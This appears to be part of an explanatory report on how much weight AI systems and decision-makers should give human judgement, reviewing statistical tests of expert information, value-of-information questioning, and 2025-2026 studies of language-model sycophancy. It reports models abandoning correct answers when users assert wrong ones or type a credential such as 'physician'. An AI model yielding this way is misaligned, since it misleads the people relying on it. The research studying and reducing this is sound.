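Alur and colleagues test whether a person adds information. Their null hypothesis is that the outcome and the person's judgement are independent given the model's inputs. In other words, for anyone who has those inputs, the judgement says nothing more about the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or nearly identical, in all the model's inputs.
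2. Add up the person's errors across the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the person's two judgements and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Add up the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how often the swapped judgements do as well as the real ones.

If the person used only the information the model has, they had no good reason to give one judgement to the first case and the other to the second, so swapping the judgements should help as often as it hurts. If the real judgements beat nearly all the swapped versions, the person was probably using information the model lacks.

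Suppose the log contains ten pumps in five matched pairs. The two pumps in each pair have the same model, age, pressure and symptoms, but one had a failing bearing and the other a sound one. The engineer got all ten right. To check whether this could be luck, we flip a coin for each pair and swap the engineer's two judgements if it lands heads. Each swap would create two errors, so the new record matches the engineer's only if all five coins land tails, which has a 1/32 chance, or about 3%. If the engineer had got one pair the wrong way round, 6 of the 32 possible patterns, or 19%, would do at least as well, so the result could easily be luck.

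Pairs with the same outcome or the same judgement provide no evidence, because swapping the judgements leaves the number of errors unchanged. So a long log may contain few useful pairs.

The test doesn't require choosing an algorithm to compare the person with. If the engineer passes, no algorithm that uses only those inputs can capture everything the engineer knows. But an assistant that reads free text will almost never get two identical descriptions. It can instead use its own estimate as the only input, pairing pumps it gave the same chance of a bearing failure and checking whether the engineer could tell them apart. Passing this version shows only that the engineer adds something to this assistant's estimates, because a better assistant might have found the same information in the text.

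### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23.

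The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
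| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors seem to have information that the checklist lacks, even though the checklist looks at least as accurate and a hospital comparing accuracy might let it decide. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, they were right in 5 of the 6 such pairs (p = 0.06).

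This result doesn't depend on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a needless admission, because each swap creates one of both errors or removes one of both. The test can't show what the doctors had noticed. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

The test assumes that the person's judgement doesn't affect the outcome. Here it might have, because urgent treatment counted as a bad outcome and is easier to give to someone already in hospital. The researchers note that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. An engineer's log has a similar weakness if nobody inspects the old bearings.

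It also takes many cases to detect modest expertise. In simulations where every pair contained one case of each outcome, 1,200 cases gave an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. In another simulation, the expert had no private information, but the researchers paired up all 500 cases even when their inputs weren't similar. The test wrongly found private information every time. If an assistant pairs a pump that is losing pressure with one that isn't, the engineer will seem to have private knowledge just because they noticed the pressure drop.

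### Finding the cases where a person helps

Exact matches are rare when a model has many inputs, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah use larger groups in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024). They choose a class of algorithms, such as all small decision trees, and sort the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary much with the outcome. The cases in a group may look different to a person, but these algorithms can't usefully tell them apart. Within each group, a simple formula predicts the outcome from the person's judgement alone.

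Compared with any algorithm in the class, this reduces the mean squared error within a group by at least

4 × (covariance of outcome and judgement)² − 2α

where α is the largest covariance with the outcome that any of the algorithms still has within the group. Suppose half the bearings in a group are failing, and the engineer blames half of them and is right 80% of the time. The covariance is 0.15, so with perfect grouping the error falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the engineer's judgements don't track the outcomes in some other group, the covariance there is zero and the formula gives them no weight. An assistant could therefore rely on the engineer for some kinds of pump and not for others.

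The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using three radiologists and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition to detect partly or fully collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But every algorithm reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and the radiologists could tell some of the real collapses in this group from the false reports. They saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from trained judgement rather than from meeting the patient.

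The gain is smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, which gives 107 correct verdicts against the algorithms' 106. The study's measure, the correlation between verdicts and the truth, favours the radiologist because an algorithm that always gives the same verdict scores zero. But if missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, a hospital would do better to follow the algorithms on these patients.

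The radiologist's "no" is still informative because it lowers the chance of a collapse from 72% to 49%. Whether that should change a patient's treatment depends on the treatment.

A second experiment used a much larger class of algorithms. People looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had escaped. A model built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of people. Yet within each subset of photos that the decision trees couldn't tell apart, people's guesses were still correlated with the outcome.

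### Information that changes nothing

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that audits like these measure the wrong thing. A person's information can improve a prediction without changing what anyone should do. To measure its value for a decision, they define *boundary regret*:

boundary regret = best expected payoff under the new estimate − expected payoff of the old action under the new estimate

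New information has no value for a decision if the old action is still the best one. Suppose leaving the bearing alone has a payoff of 0, while replacing it has a payoff of 6 if it is failing and −4 if it is sound. The assistant initially estimates a 0.30 probability that the bearing is failing, so replacing it has an expected payoff of 0.30 × 6 − 0.70 × 4, or −1, and the assistant recommends leaving it alone. If the engineer's message moves the estimate to 0.50, the expected payoff of replacement becomes 1, and the recommendation should change.

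Now suppose replacing a failing bearing pays only 1, perhaps because a spare pump can take over if this one seizes.

| Payoff if failing / if sound | Expected payoff at 0.30 | Expected payoff at 0.50 | Boundary regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 / −4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 / −4 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The engineer knows exactly as much in both rows. What differs is the cut-off above which replacement is worthwhile:

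cut-off = loss if sound / (loss if sound + gain if failing)

This gives 0.40 for the first row and 0.80 for the second. With the second row's payoffs, even taking "90% sure" at face value wouldn't change the decision, because it raises the estimate to only 0.79.

The cut-off also shows how precisely the assistant needs to know the engineer's reliability. If the assistant can only place the estimate between 0.52 and 0.79, that wide range is still entirely above 0.40 and below 0.80, so the assistant can make a recommendation in either case without learning more about the engineer.

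An assistant has to decide whether to ask for someone's view before it knows what they will say. Shah and colleagues prove, with a proof they also checked by computer, that the value of asking equals the average boundary regret over the possible replies. Before a reply arrives, a well-calibrated assistant expects its estimate to stay the same on average. The average payoff of sticking with the old action therefore stays the same too, so any gain has to come from replies that make the assistant switch.

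Suppose the engineer would write "90% sure" for 70% of failing bearings and 30% of sound ones. If the starting estimate that the bearing is failing is 0.30, the chance of getting that message is 42%. With payoffs of 6 for removing a failing bearing and −4 for removing a sound one, the message has a boundary regret of 1. If the engineer doesn't send it, the estimate drops to 0.16 and the bearing stays in, so the boundary regret is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.42. With payoffs of 1 and −4, asking is worth nothing because the bearing stays in either way.

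*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a related test for past cases. The test uses people's decisions as a stand-in for their private information and checks whether adding those decisions to the model's inputs raises the best achievable payoff.

### Chest X-rays under three payoff schemes

Shah and colleagues tested their idea on one X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays. For each of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, they measured how much the radiologist's verdict improved the prediction on each X-ray, and how strongly this improvement correlated with boundary regret. They repeated this under three payoff schemes.

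| What pays most | Cut-off for treating | Average correlation | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of correct decision pay the same | 1/2 | +0.477 | 11.2% |
| Treating a sick patient pays five times as much | 1/6 | −0.051 | 28.3% |
| Clearing a healthy patient pays five times as much | 5/6 | −0.112 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the tenth of X-rays on which the radiologist disagreed most with the classifier. Under the third scheme, the classifier rarely gave estimates near 5/6, so even a strong disagreement almost never changed the decision. In 18 of the 25 pairs, no verdict changed any decision, and the −0.112 comes from the other seven.

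The negative correlations matter less than the drop from the first scheme to the others. With six classifiers and eight radiologists, the average correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the middle one changed sign. The researchers also treated the majority vote of other radiologists as the correct answer, which could make the radiologists look better informed than they were.

The researchers then asked which X-rays a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can afford to have only some reviewed. People who review the behaviour of AI systems face the same problem. The table gives the average gain in payoff per X-ray when a radiologist reviews 10% of them, for each way of choosing that 10%.

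| Payoffs | Highest expected boundary regret | Closest to the cut-off | Most added information expected | At random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.0883 | 0.0743 | 0.0455 | 0.0392 |
| Treating the sick pays more | 0.0999 | 0.0965 | 0.0610 | 0.0534 |
| Clearing the healthy pays more | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |

Choosing by added information did only slightly better than choosing at random under the first two schemes, and no better under the third. Boundary regret did best under the first scheme, where it beat closeness to the cut-off in 24 of 25 pairs and tied in the other. But closeness to the cut-off achieved 84% of that gain without any information about the radiologist. An assistant that knows little about its user can therefore get much of the benefit by consulting the user whenever its own estimate is near the cut-off.

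### Where boundary regret can mislead

Boundary regret depends on having the right payoffs. When the researchers ranked X-rays using equal payoffs but scored the results as if treating the sick were worth five times as much, the hospital lost about 30% of the gain from reviewing 10% of the X-rays. The top 10% ranked with equal payoffs had no X-rays in common with the top 10% ranked with the payoffs used for scoring.

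It also depends on well-calibrated estimates. In simulated cases where the person's view had no value for the decision, multiplying or dividing the odds of one estimate by about 2.7 could make up to half of the cases look worth reviewing. In a simulation where a safe option was always best, the same error in the combined estimate made 23% to 40% of cases look worth reviewing. An assistant that takes an overconfident user at face value would make this kind of error.

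A more basic limit is that boundary regret is calculated separately for each piece of information. With the 1 and −4 payoffs, replacement is justified only if the estimate is above 0.80. The engineer's message raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, and a hot bearing housing, with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise it from 0.30 to 0.72, so neither is enough alone. Together they would raise it to 0.86, if they are independent evidence. An assistant that dismissed each as worthless would wrongly recommend against replacement.

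The theory also assumes a fixed list of actions, but the engineer might add an option the assistant hadn't considered, such as running the plant at half speed until the weekend. And if the engineer asks how likely the bearing is to be failing, the assistant has to give a probability, so any information that improves that estimate is useful even when it doesn't change the recommendation.

### Answering, asking or stating both views

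Suppose the engineer has written "90% sure", the assistant estimates a 0.50 probability that the bearing is failing, and replacement is worth 6 if the bearing is failing and −4 if it is sound. Recommending replacement now is worth 1 on average. The assistant can instead ask the engineer to measure the temperature of the bearing housing first. The housing is unusually hot for 60% of failing bearings and 10% of sound ones.

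There is a 35% chance that the housing is hot. If it is, the estimate rises to 0.86 and replacing the bearing has an expected payoff of 4.6. Otherwise the estimate falls to 0.31, the bearing stays in, and the payoff is 0. The average is 1.6, so asking raises the expected payoff by 0.6, before subtracting any loss from asking. If the loss of 4 represents a day of lost production, asking is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about three and a half hours of production.

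Delay can do harm beyond taking up the engineer's time. The pump may keep running while the engineer fetches a thermometer, and the bearing could seize. If that would cost another 20, asking is not worthwhile when a failing bearing has more than a 6% chance of seizing in that time.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a method for language models. The model estimates how much each possible question would improve its final choice, subtracts a penalty for each question, and asks the best one if the result is above zero. The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

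A common alternative, to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, doesn't account for the stakes. 80% confidence may be enough to guess an animal but too little to diagnose a disease.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. On a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. It also applies the same penalty to every question, while a real user may be happy to answer two but resent a third.

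Well-chosen questions take up less of the user's time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about the missing details that mattered most to the result. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator. The trained model helped them get closer to the picture with fewer questions and in less time.

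Sometimes it is better to answer first and let the user object. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to compare asking first with answering immediately and accepting a correction. When corrections took little effort, their method often calculated that asking first had no benefit, and it asked less. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment, and they generally asked for fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer.

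These three studies are mainly about finding out what a user wants or has in mind, and users are usually right about that. The engineer could more easily be wrong about whether the bearing is failing. If the assistant recommends cleaning the strainer and the engineer replies "No, it's the bearing", that correction is another claim for the assistant to weigh. A wrong answer from the assistant is also easy to correct only if the engineer objects before acting on it.

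The assistant can also give both its own estimate and the engineer's, with the reasons for each and the cut-off for replacing the bearing. This is most useful when the engineer knows the payoffs better than the assistant does. Suppose the assistant's estimate is 0.50 and it thinks the 6 and −4 payoffs are as likely to apply as the 1 and −4 payoffs, but the engineer knows which pair applies.

| What the assistant does | Average payoff before costs |
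| --- | --- |
| Recommends replacing the bearing | −0.25 |
| Recommends leaving it | 0 |
| States both views, and the engineer accepts 0.50 | 0.50 |
| States both views, and the engineer still acts on 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Asks for the temperature, then recommends | 0.85 |

Stating both views works well if the engineer takes the assistant's estimate seriously. If they don't, they will replace the bearing under either set of payoffs, just as if the assistant had agreed with them. The assistant should therefore make its own estimate clear and explain why it doesn't take the 90% at face value.

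In this example the temperature reading is worth the most, partly because it removes the need to know the payoffs. Under either set of payoffs, a hot housing justifies replacement and a cool one doesn't. But if getting the reading lowers the payoff by more than 0.35, stating both views is better, provided the engineer will listen.

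## How language models respond to users' claims

An ideal assistant would change its estimate more for an engineer who has heard the pump than for one who is guessing. Current language models give more weight to sources that sound reliable. But they also abandon correct answers when a user merely asserts something else, and the usual remedies make them less likely to accept good corrections.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

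Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions from academic subjects and kept those that the models answered correctly on their own. Then they asked again with an added sentence, such as "I believe the answer is C", endorsing the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model. The sentence came either with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered.

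The researchers kept the wrong option fixed and changed who endorsed it. Models followed users more often than they followed a friend or another person without credentials, but they followed experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources far more often than they followed users. A lookup tool that the model itself called was especially persuasive, but most models gave nearly as much weight to a user who only reported what the tool had returned. A model may therefore give an engineer who types "the vibration meter says it's the bearing" almost as much weight as it would give the meter itself.

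Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time). Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio between the option the source picks and any other option is then 81 for the 90% source, 9 for the 50% source and 2.25 for the 20% source. If a model is 90% sure of its own answer, with the rest of its probability spread evenly, and the 90% source picks a different option, the model should consider the two answers equally likely. It should keep its own answer if either of the other sources disagrees.

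In another version, a user and a more credible source each supported a different wrong option in the same prompt. When models changed their answer, they chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

### Claimed expertise

Two studies from early 2026 looked more closely at how models respond to claims of expertise. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to friends, domain experts or other language models. Whatever the label, the attributed answers were right half the time. When a wrong answer to a reading question was attributed to nine experts, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time. When it was attributed to nine other language models, they did so 16.0% of the time. The models got about 11% of these questions wrong without advice, so the other language models had little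 influence, and friends had about as little.

When one expert disagreed with one language model, the models being tested changed their answers on only 7% of the reading questions, but 91% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When a friend replaced the expert, 40% of the changes were towards the friend's answer.

The expert label carried no information in this experiment, but the models had no way to detect that. Nine experts who agree are usually right, so following them can be reasonable. More worryingly, the label was just a word in the prompt that any user could type.

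Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the claimed rank of a single adviser and tested 11 open-weight models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of a set of medical exam questions correctly on its own. Its score rose to 92% when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A wrong endorsement from a first-year medical student lowered its score only to 52%. The model also became more confident when it adopted the physician's wrong answer.

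Mammen and colleagues report that reasoning models were about as easy to mislead as other models. However, they took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without letting it write out its reasoning first. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

### Inferring expertise from how someone writes

Few users state their level of expertise, so an assistant would often have to infer it from the conversation. Mammen and colleagues found indirect evidence that models detect expertise from writing style. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in four styles without saying who was speaking. For the science questions, the styles ranged from a high schooler's to a professor's. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between the most and least expert styles. Subtracting this difference from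 the model's activity as it ran made the model less easily misled by people labelled as experts. Expert-sounding writing and an expert label therefore seem to affect the model in partly the same way.

But all those answers were correct and differed only in style, so the model could have been responding to polish, which any user can get from a chatbot, rather than to knowledge. A better test would have the model estimate a person's skill from a conversation, then check whether the estimate predicts how well that person does on new questions.

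### More weight for the user than for a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues asked models how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture. The models gave a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a third party identified only by first name, and with the same opinion from the user.

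The table gives the average shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A shift of 0.07 raises a probability from 50% to 52%, and a shift of 1.16 raises it from 50% to 76%.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
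| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The comparison is fair here because the user had no better access to the facts than the stranger did. It would be unfair to the engineer, whose claim deserves more weight than a stranger's because the engineer is standing next to the pump.

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before some piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence was if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. From those three numbers they calculated the probability of the outcome after the evidence, and compared it with the probability the model stated. Before anyone had offered an opinion, GPT-4o mini was typically off by 20 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 27.

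Adding the user's opinion changed these averages very little, because it had opposite effects in different cases. It increased GPT-4o mini's typical error by about 10 points where the model had already moved too far towards the outcome, and reduced it by about as much where the model had moved too little. The researchers regard that improvement as an accident. Their benchmark does not treat the user's opinion as evidence, so it can count a justified shift towards an informed user as an error.

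They then trained the smallest Llama model to give answers closer to the ones Bayes' rule implied. In one version of the training, the extra shift for the user, compared with a third party, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66, so the user's opinion still moved the model by 0.78 in total. Measuring only the gap between the two would make the training look much more effective than it was.

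### Claims inside a task

Newer models vary widely in how much they follow users. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote roughly 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and some from users who seemed to doubt it. They removed prompts that contained new evidence. Other models judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The Pander Score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. At a score of 28, a model that gives a claim a 35% chance when the user is 10% sure of it would give it a 65% chance when the user is 90% sure.

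In conversation, the flagship models' scores ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores were higher, from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The researchers counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. An engineer who asks "Is it the bearing?" might therefore hear more doubt than one who asks for a purchase order for a new bearing.

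A score of zero is ideal on these claims because the users had nothing to add, but on questions where users have private knowledge, an assistant that scored zero would be ignoring them.

### Less yielding, but also less learning

An assistant could get a low sycophancy score by never changing its answers. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, and had a user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. On this mixed set, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

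Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but these figures don't show which model handled the claims better. Half of the claims were correct, so an assistant that either ignored them all or accepted them all would finish with half the answers right. A useful comparison would measure whether each model accepts correct claims more often than wrong ones, which an average over both kinds can't show.

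Simple remedies for sycophancy had a similar side effect. The researchers tried instructing models, for example, not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. For two open-weight models, they also tried adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered. Although the instructions mentioned only the user, the models also became less likely to follow credible sources. Across models and remedies, the drop in deference to users correlated with the drop in deference to credible sources at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. A high correlation doesn't mean that the two drops were the same size, so some remedies may still be worth using.

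### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The two behaviours could be correlated without sharing a cause inside the model. To find out, Shapira and colleagues removed part of what produces sycophancy in two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked whether anything else changed. A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and *pruning* a weight means setting it to zero.

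For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples in which it gave up a correct answer because a user doubted it or suggested another. They then estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they removed each weight. The estimate for a weight w is the average of

−w × (rate of change of the loss with respect to w)

where the loss is minus the logarithm of the reply's probability. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

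On new questions of the same kinds, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. When users argued for the wrong answer, the rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Most scores on general tests changed little.

The 512 examples included no sources other than the user, but the pruned models also responded less to reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported.

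| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User, correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| User, wrong | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, correct | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source, wrong | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, pruning halved the effect of correct claims but reduced the effect of wrong ones by only 35% to 40%. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of correct claims by 25% to 30% and that of wrong ones by more, 36% to 42%.

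The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. This recovered 39% of the weights found by the original search in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original search with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70%, while a search based on plain factual recall recovered about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many may be separate. It is not yet known whether the same is true of larger models.

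### Seeking approval or weighing evidence

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn to give replies people approve of. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate a reply higher when it agrees with them, so the training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy about facts is better understood as a general tendency to update on whatever is in the prompt, which gives too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion.

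The researchers tested the two explanations by changing who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that their score depended only on being correct. If the models were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less in private, but the user's wrong claim influenced them about equally in both conditions. The researchers confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information in another task where it mattered.

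This is good evidence against the view that a model has the correct answer internally and agrees only to please an observer, but weaker evidence against the view that the habit came from raters' approval. A model that learned to agree because raters liked agreement could keep agreeing when nobody is watching.

The updating account explains why strangers and textbooks also change models' answers, and why better sources change them more. Shapira and colleagues and Atwell and colleagues both found that users have more influence than unnamed third parties, which approval-seeking would naturally explain. Approval-seeking may also explain flattery better, since pruning the weights behind factual sycophancy didn't consistently reduce the models' excessive praise for users' work or their support for users in personal disputes.

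The two accounts suggest different remedies. If approval is the problem, developers should stop rewarding agreement. If models weigh evidence badly, developers also have to teach them how much weight to give each kind of claim, or the models will resist users' claims even when the users are right.

### Yielding and the model's own confidence

An assistant should abandon an answer more readily when it is less sure of it. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested whether models do this by telling seven models that their answers were wrong and recording which answers they kept. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its answer being correct and, for the open-weight models, also by how consistently it answered when asked repeatedly.

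Models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, but the relationship was moderate. They sometimes changed answers they were confident in and kept ones they weren't. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models did no better than much smaller open-weight ones. All of these models are now old. Good calibration didn't guarantee consistency, so a model's confidence can accurately reflect how reliable its answers are and still not guide its response when a user objects.

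The researchers asked the open-weight models to end each answer with a percentage confidence. The models' yielding then tracked their confidence more closely when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but there was almost no improvement with the other measure.

Models can also fail to use the confidence a user states. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) gave several older models wrong suggestions about how conversations would end (*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*). Some suggestions came with "I am about 80% sure I am correct" and others with "about 20% sure". Qwen2 72B lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the user said they were 80% sure and 17 points when the user said they were 20% sure. Llama 3.1 8B lost 49 and 48 points, respectively.

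The two statements should have had very different effects. A user who says they are 20% sure that a negotiation will end in a deal is saying that it probably won't. But the models mostly responded to the suggestion, and the number attached to it made little difference.

### Training models to update selectively

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to train models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. They used four small open-weight models and four sets of questions on facts, common misconceptions and mathematics. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user named a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence.

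Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones when shown evidence. Qwen3 8B gave up 17% and corrected 54%. For all four models, the correction rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the evidence came as the user's own claim, beginning "I think", than when it came as a reference note. The models could therefore accept a user's unsupported opinion too readily and still give too little weight to a user's evidence.

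The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. Training only against pressure often made models worse at using evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 points, but its rate of using evidence to correct itself fell by about 50. Training only on evidence could make models give in to pressure more often. On mathematics questions, it raised Llama's correction rate by 15 points, but also raised its rate of giving in to pressure by 12.

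Training on both at once worked better. On questions about little-known people and things, it reduced Llama's yielding to pressure by 47 points and raised its correction rate by 14 to 20. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities didn't improve together. Three of those seven involved Qwen3, which had the least room to improve at resisting pressure. It seems models can be trained to update selectively, but not yet reliably.

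Letting models reason before they answer may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much a model may say before it answers. When models can reason first, even an uninformative challenge can prompt them to find their own mistakes. Many of the experiments above left little room for reasoning. Shapira and colleagues asked only for an option letter, and Bajaj and Tiganj only for a yes or no, so an assistant that reasons at length may respond differently.

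### A test that counts both errors

To find out whether an assistant can tell private knowledge from overconfidence, testers need users who have private knowledge and users who don't, and both kinds must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. They could run the test as follows:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes, such as pumps that a crew later opened, and withhold a useful fact about each one from the assistant.
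2. Record the assistant's first answer and the probability it gives.
3. Have a user contradict that answer. Informed users have seen the withheld fact and uninformed users haven't.
4. Give the assistant a fair way to tell them apart, such as a log of each user's past answers or the chance to ask questions. If the messages are identical and there is nothing else to go on, no assistant could pass.
5. Have every user sound equally sure, then repeat the test with different levels of stated confidence.
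6. Repeat it with short and long replies, and with the claim built into a task.

Testers should report both the share of wrong claims the assistant accepts and the share of correct claims it rejects. In a hypothetical test, 80 of 100 informed users who contradict the assistant are right, compared with only 20 of 100 uninformed users.

| Assistant | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected | Errors in 200 cases |
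| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Accepts every claim | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Accepts half the claims at random | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Accepts only informed users' claims | 20% | 20% | 40 |

A test that counted only the wrong claims accepted would put the assistant that never changes its answer in first place. Counting how often each assistant changes its answer wouldn't distinguish the last two in the table, which both do so in 100 of the 200 cases.

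Testers should also report both rates separately for informed and uninformed users. This requires more cases than the totals suggest, since only 20 of the informed users here are wrong. If the assistant accepts half of those 20 claims, the rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 claims. Testers can collect extra cases of the rare kinds, but they should weight the results back to the proportions they expect in real use. Otherwise informed users would be wrong as often as they were right, like the experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, and an assistant that sensibly trusted them would seem to accept too many false claims.

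## Weighting human input in the oversight of AI

Developers pay people to rate a model's replies and then train the model on the ratings. Companies also appoint people to correct a running AI system or shut it down. These overseers can have private knowledge or be overconfident, just as users can, but trusting them too much or too little has wider effects. A bad rating can change the model's answers to everyone, and a shutdown order may be the last chance to prevent harm.

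### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

Suppose the pump assistant's developer hires three engineers, Ana, Ben and Cara, to mark 100 of its diagnoses as good or bad. Nobody opens the pumps, so there are no correct answers to score the engineers against. The developer can still estimate how often each of them is right, using a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts from the majority vote on each item and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

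1. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the current best guesses.
2. Put those error rates into Bayes' rule to work out how likely each label is to be true.

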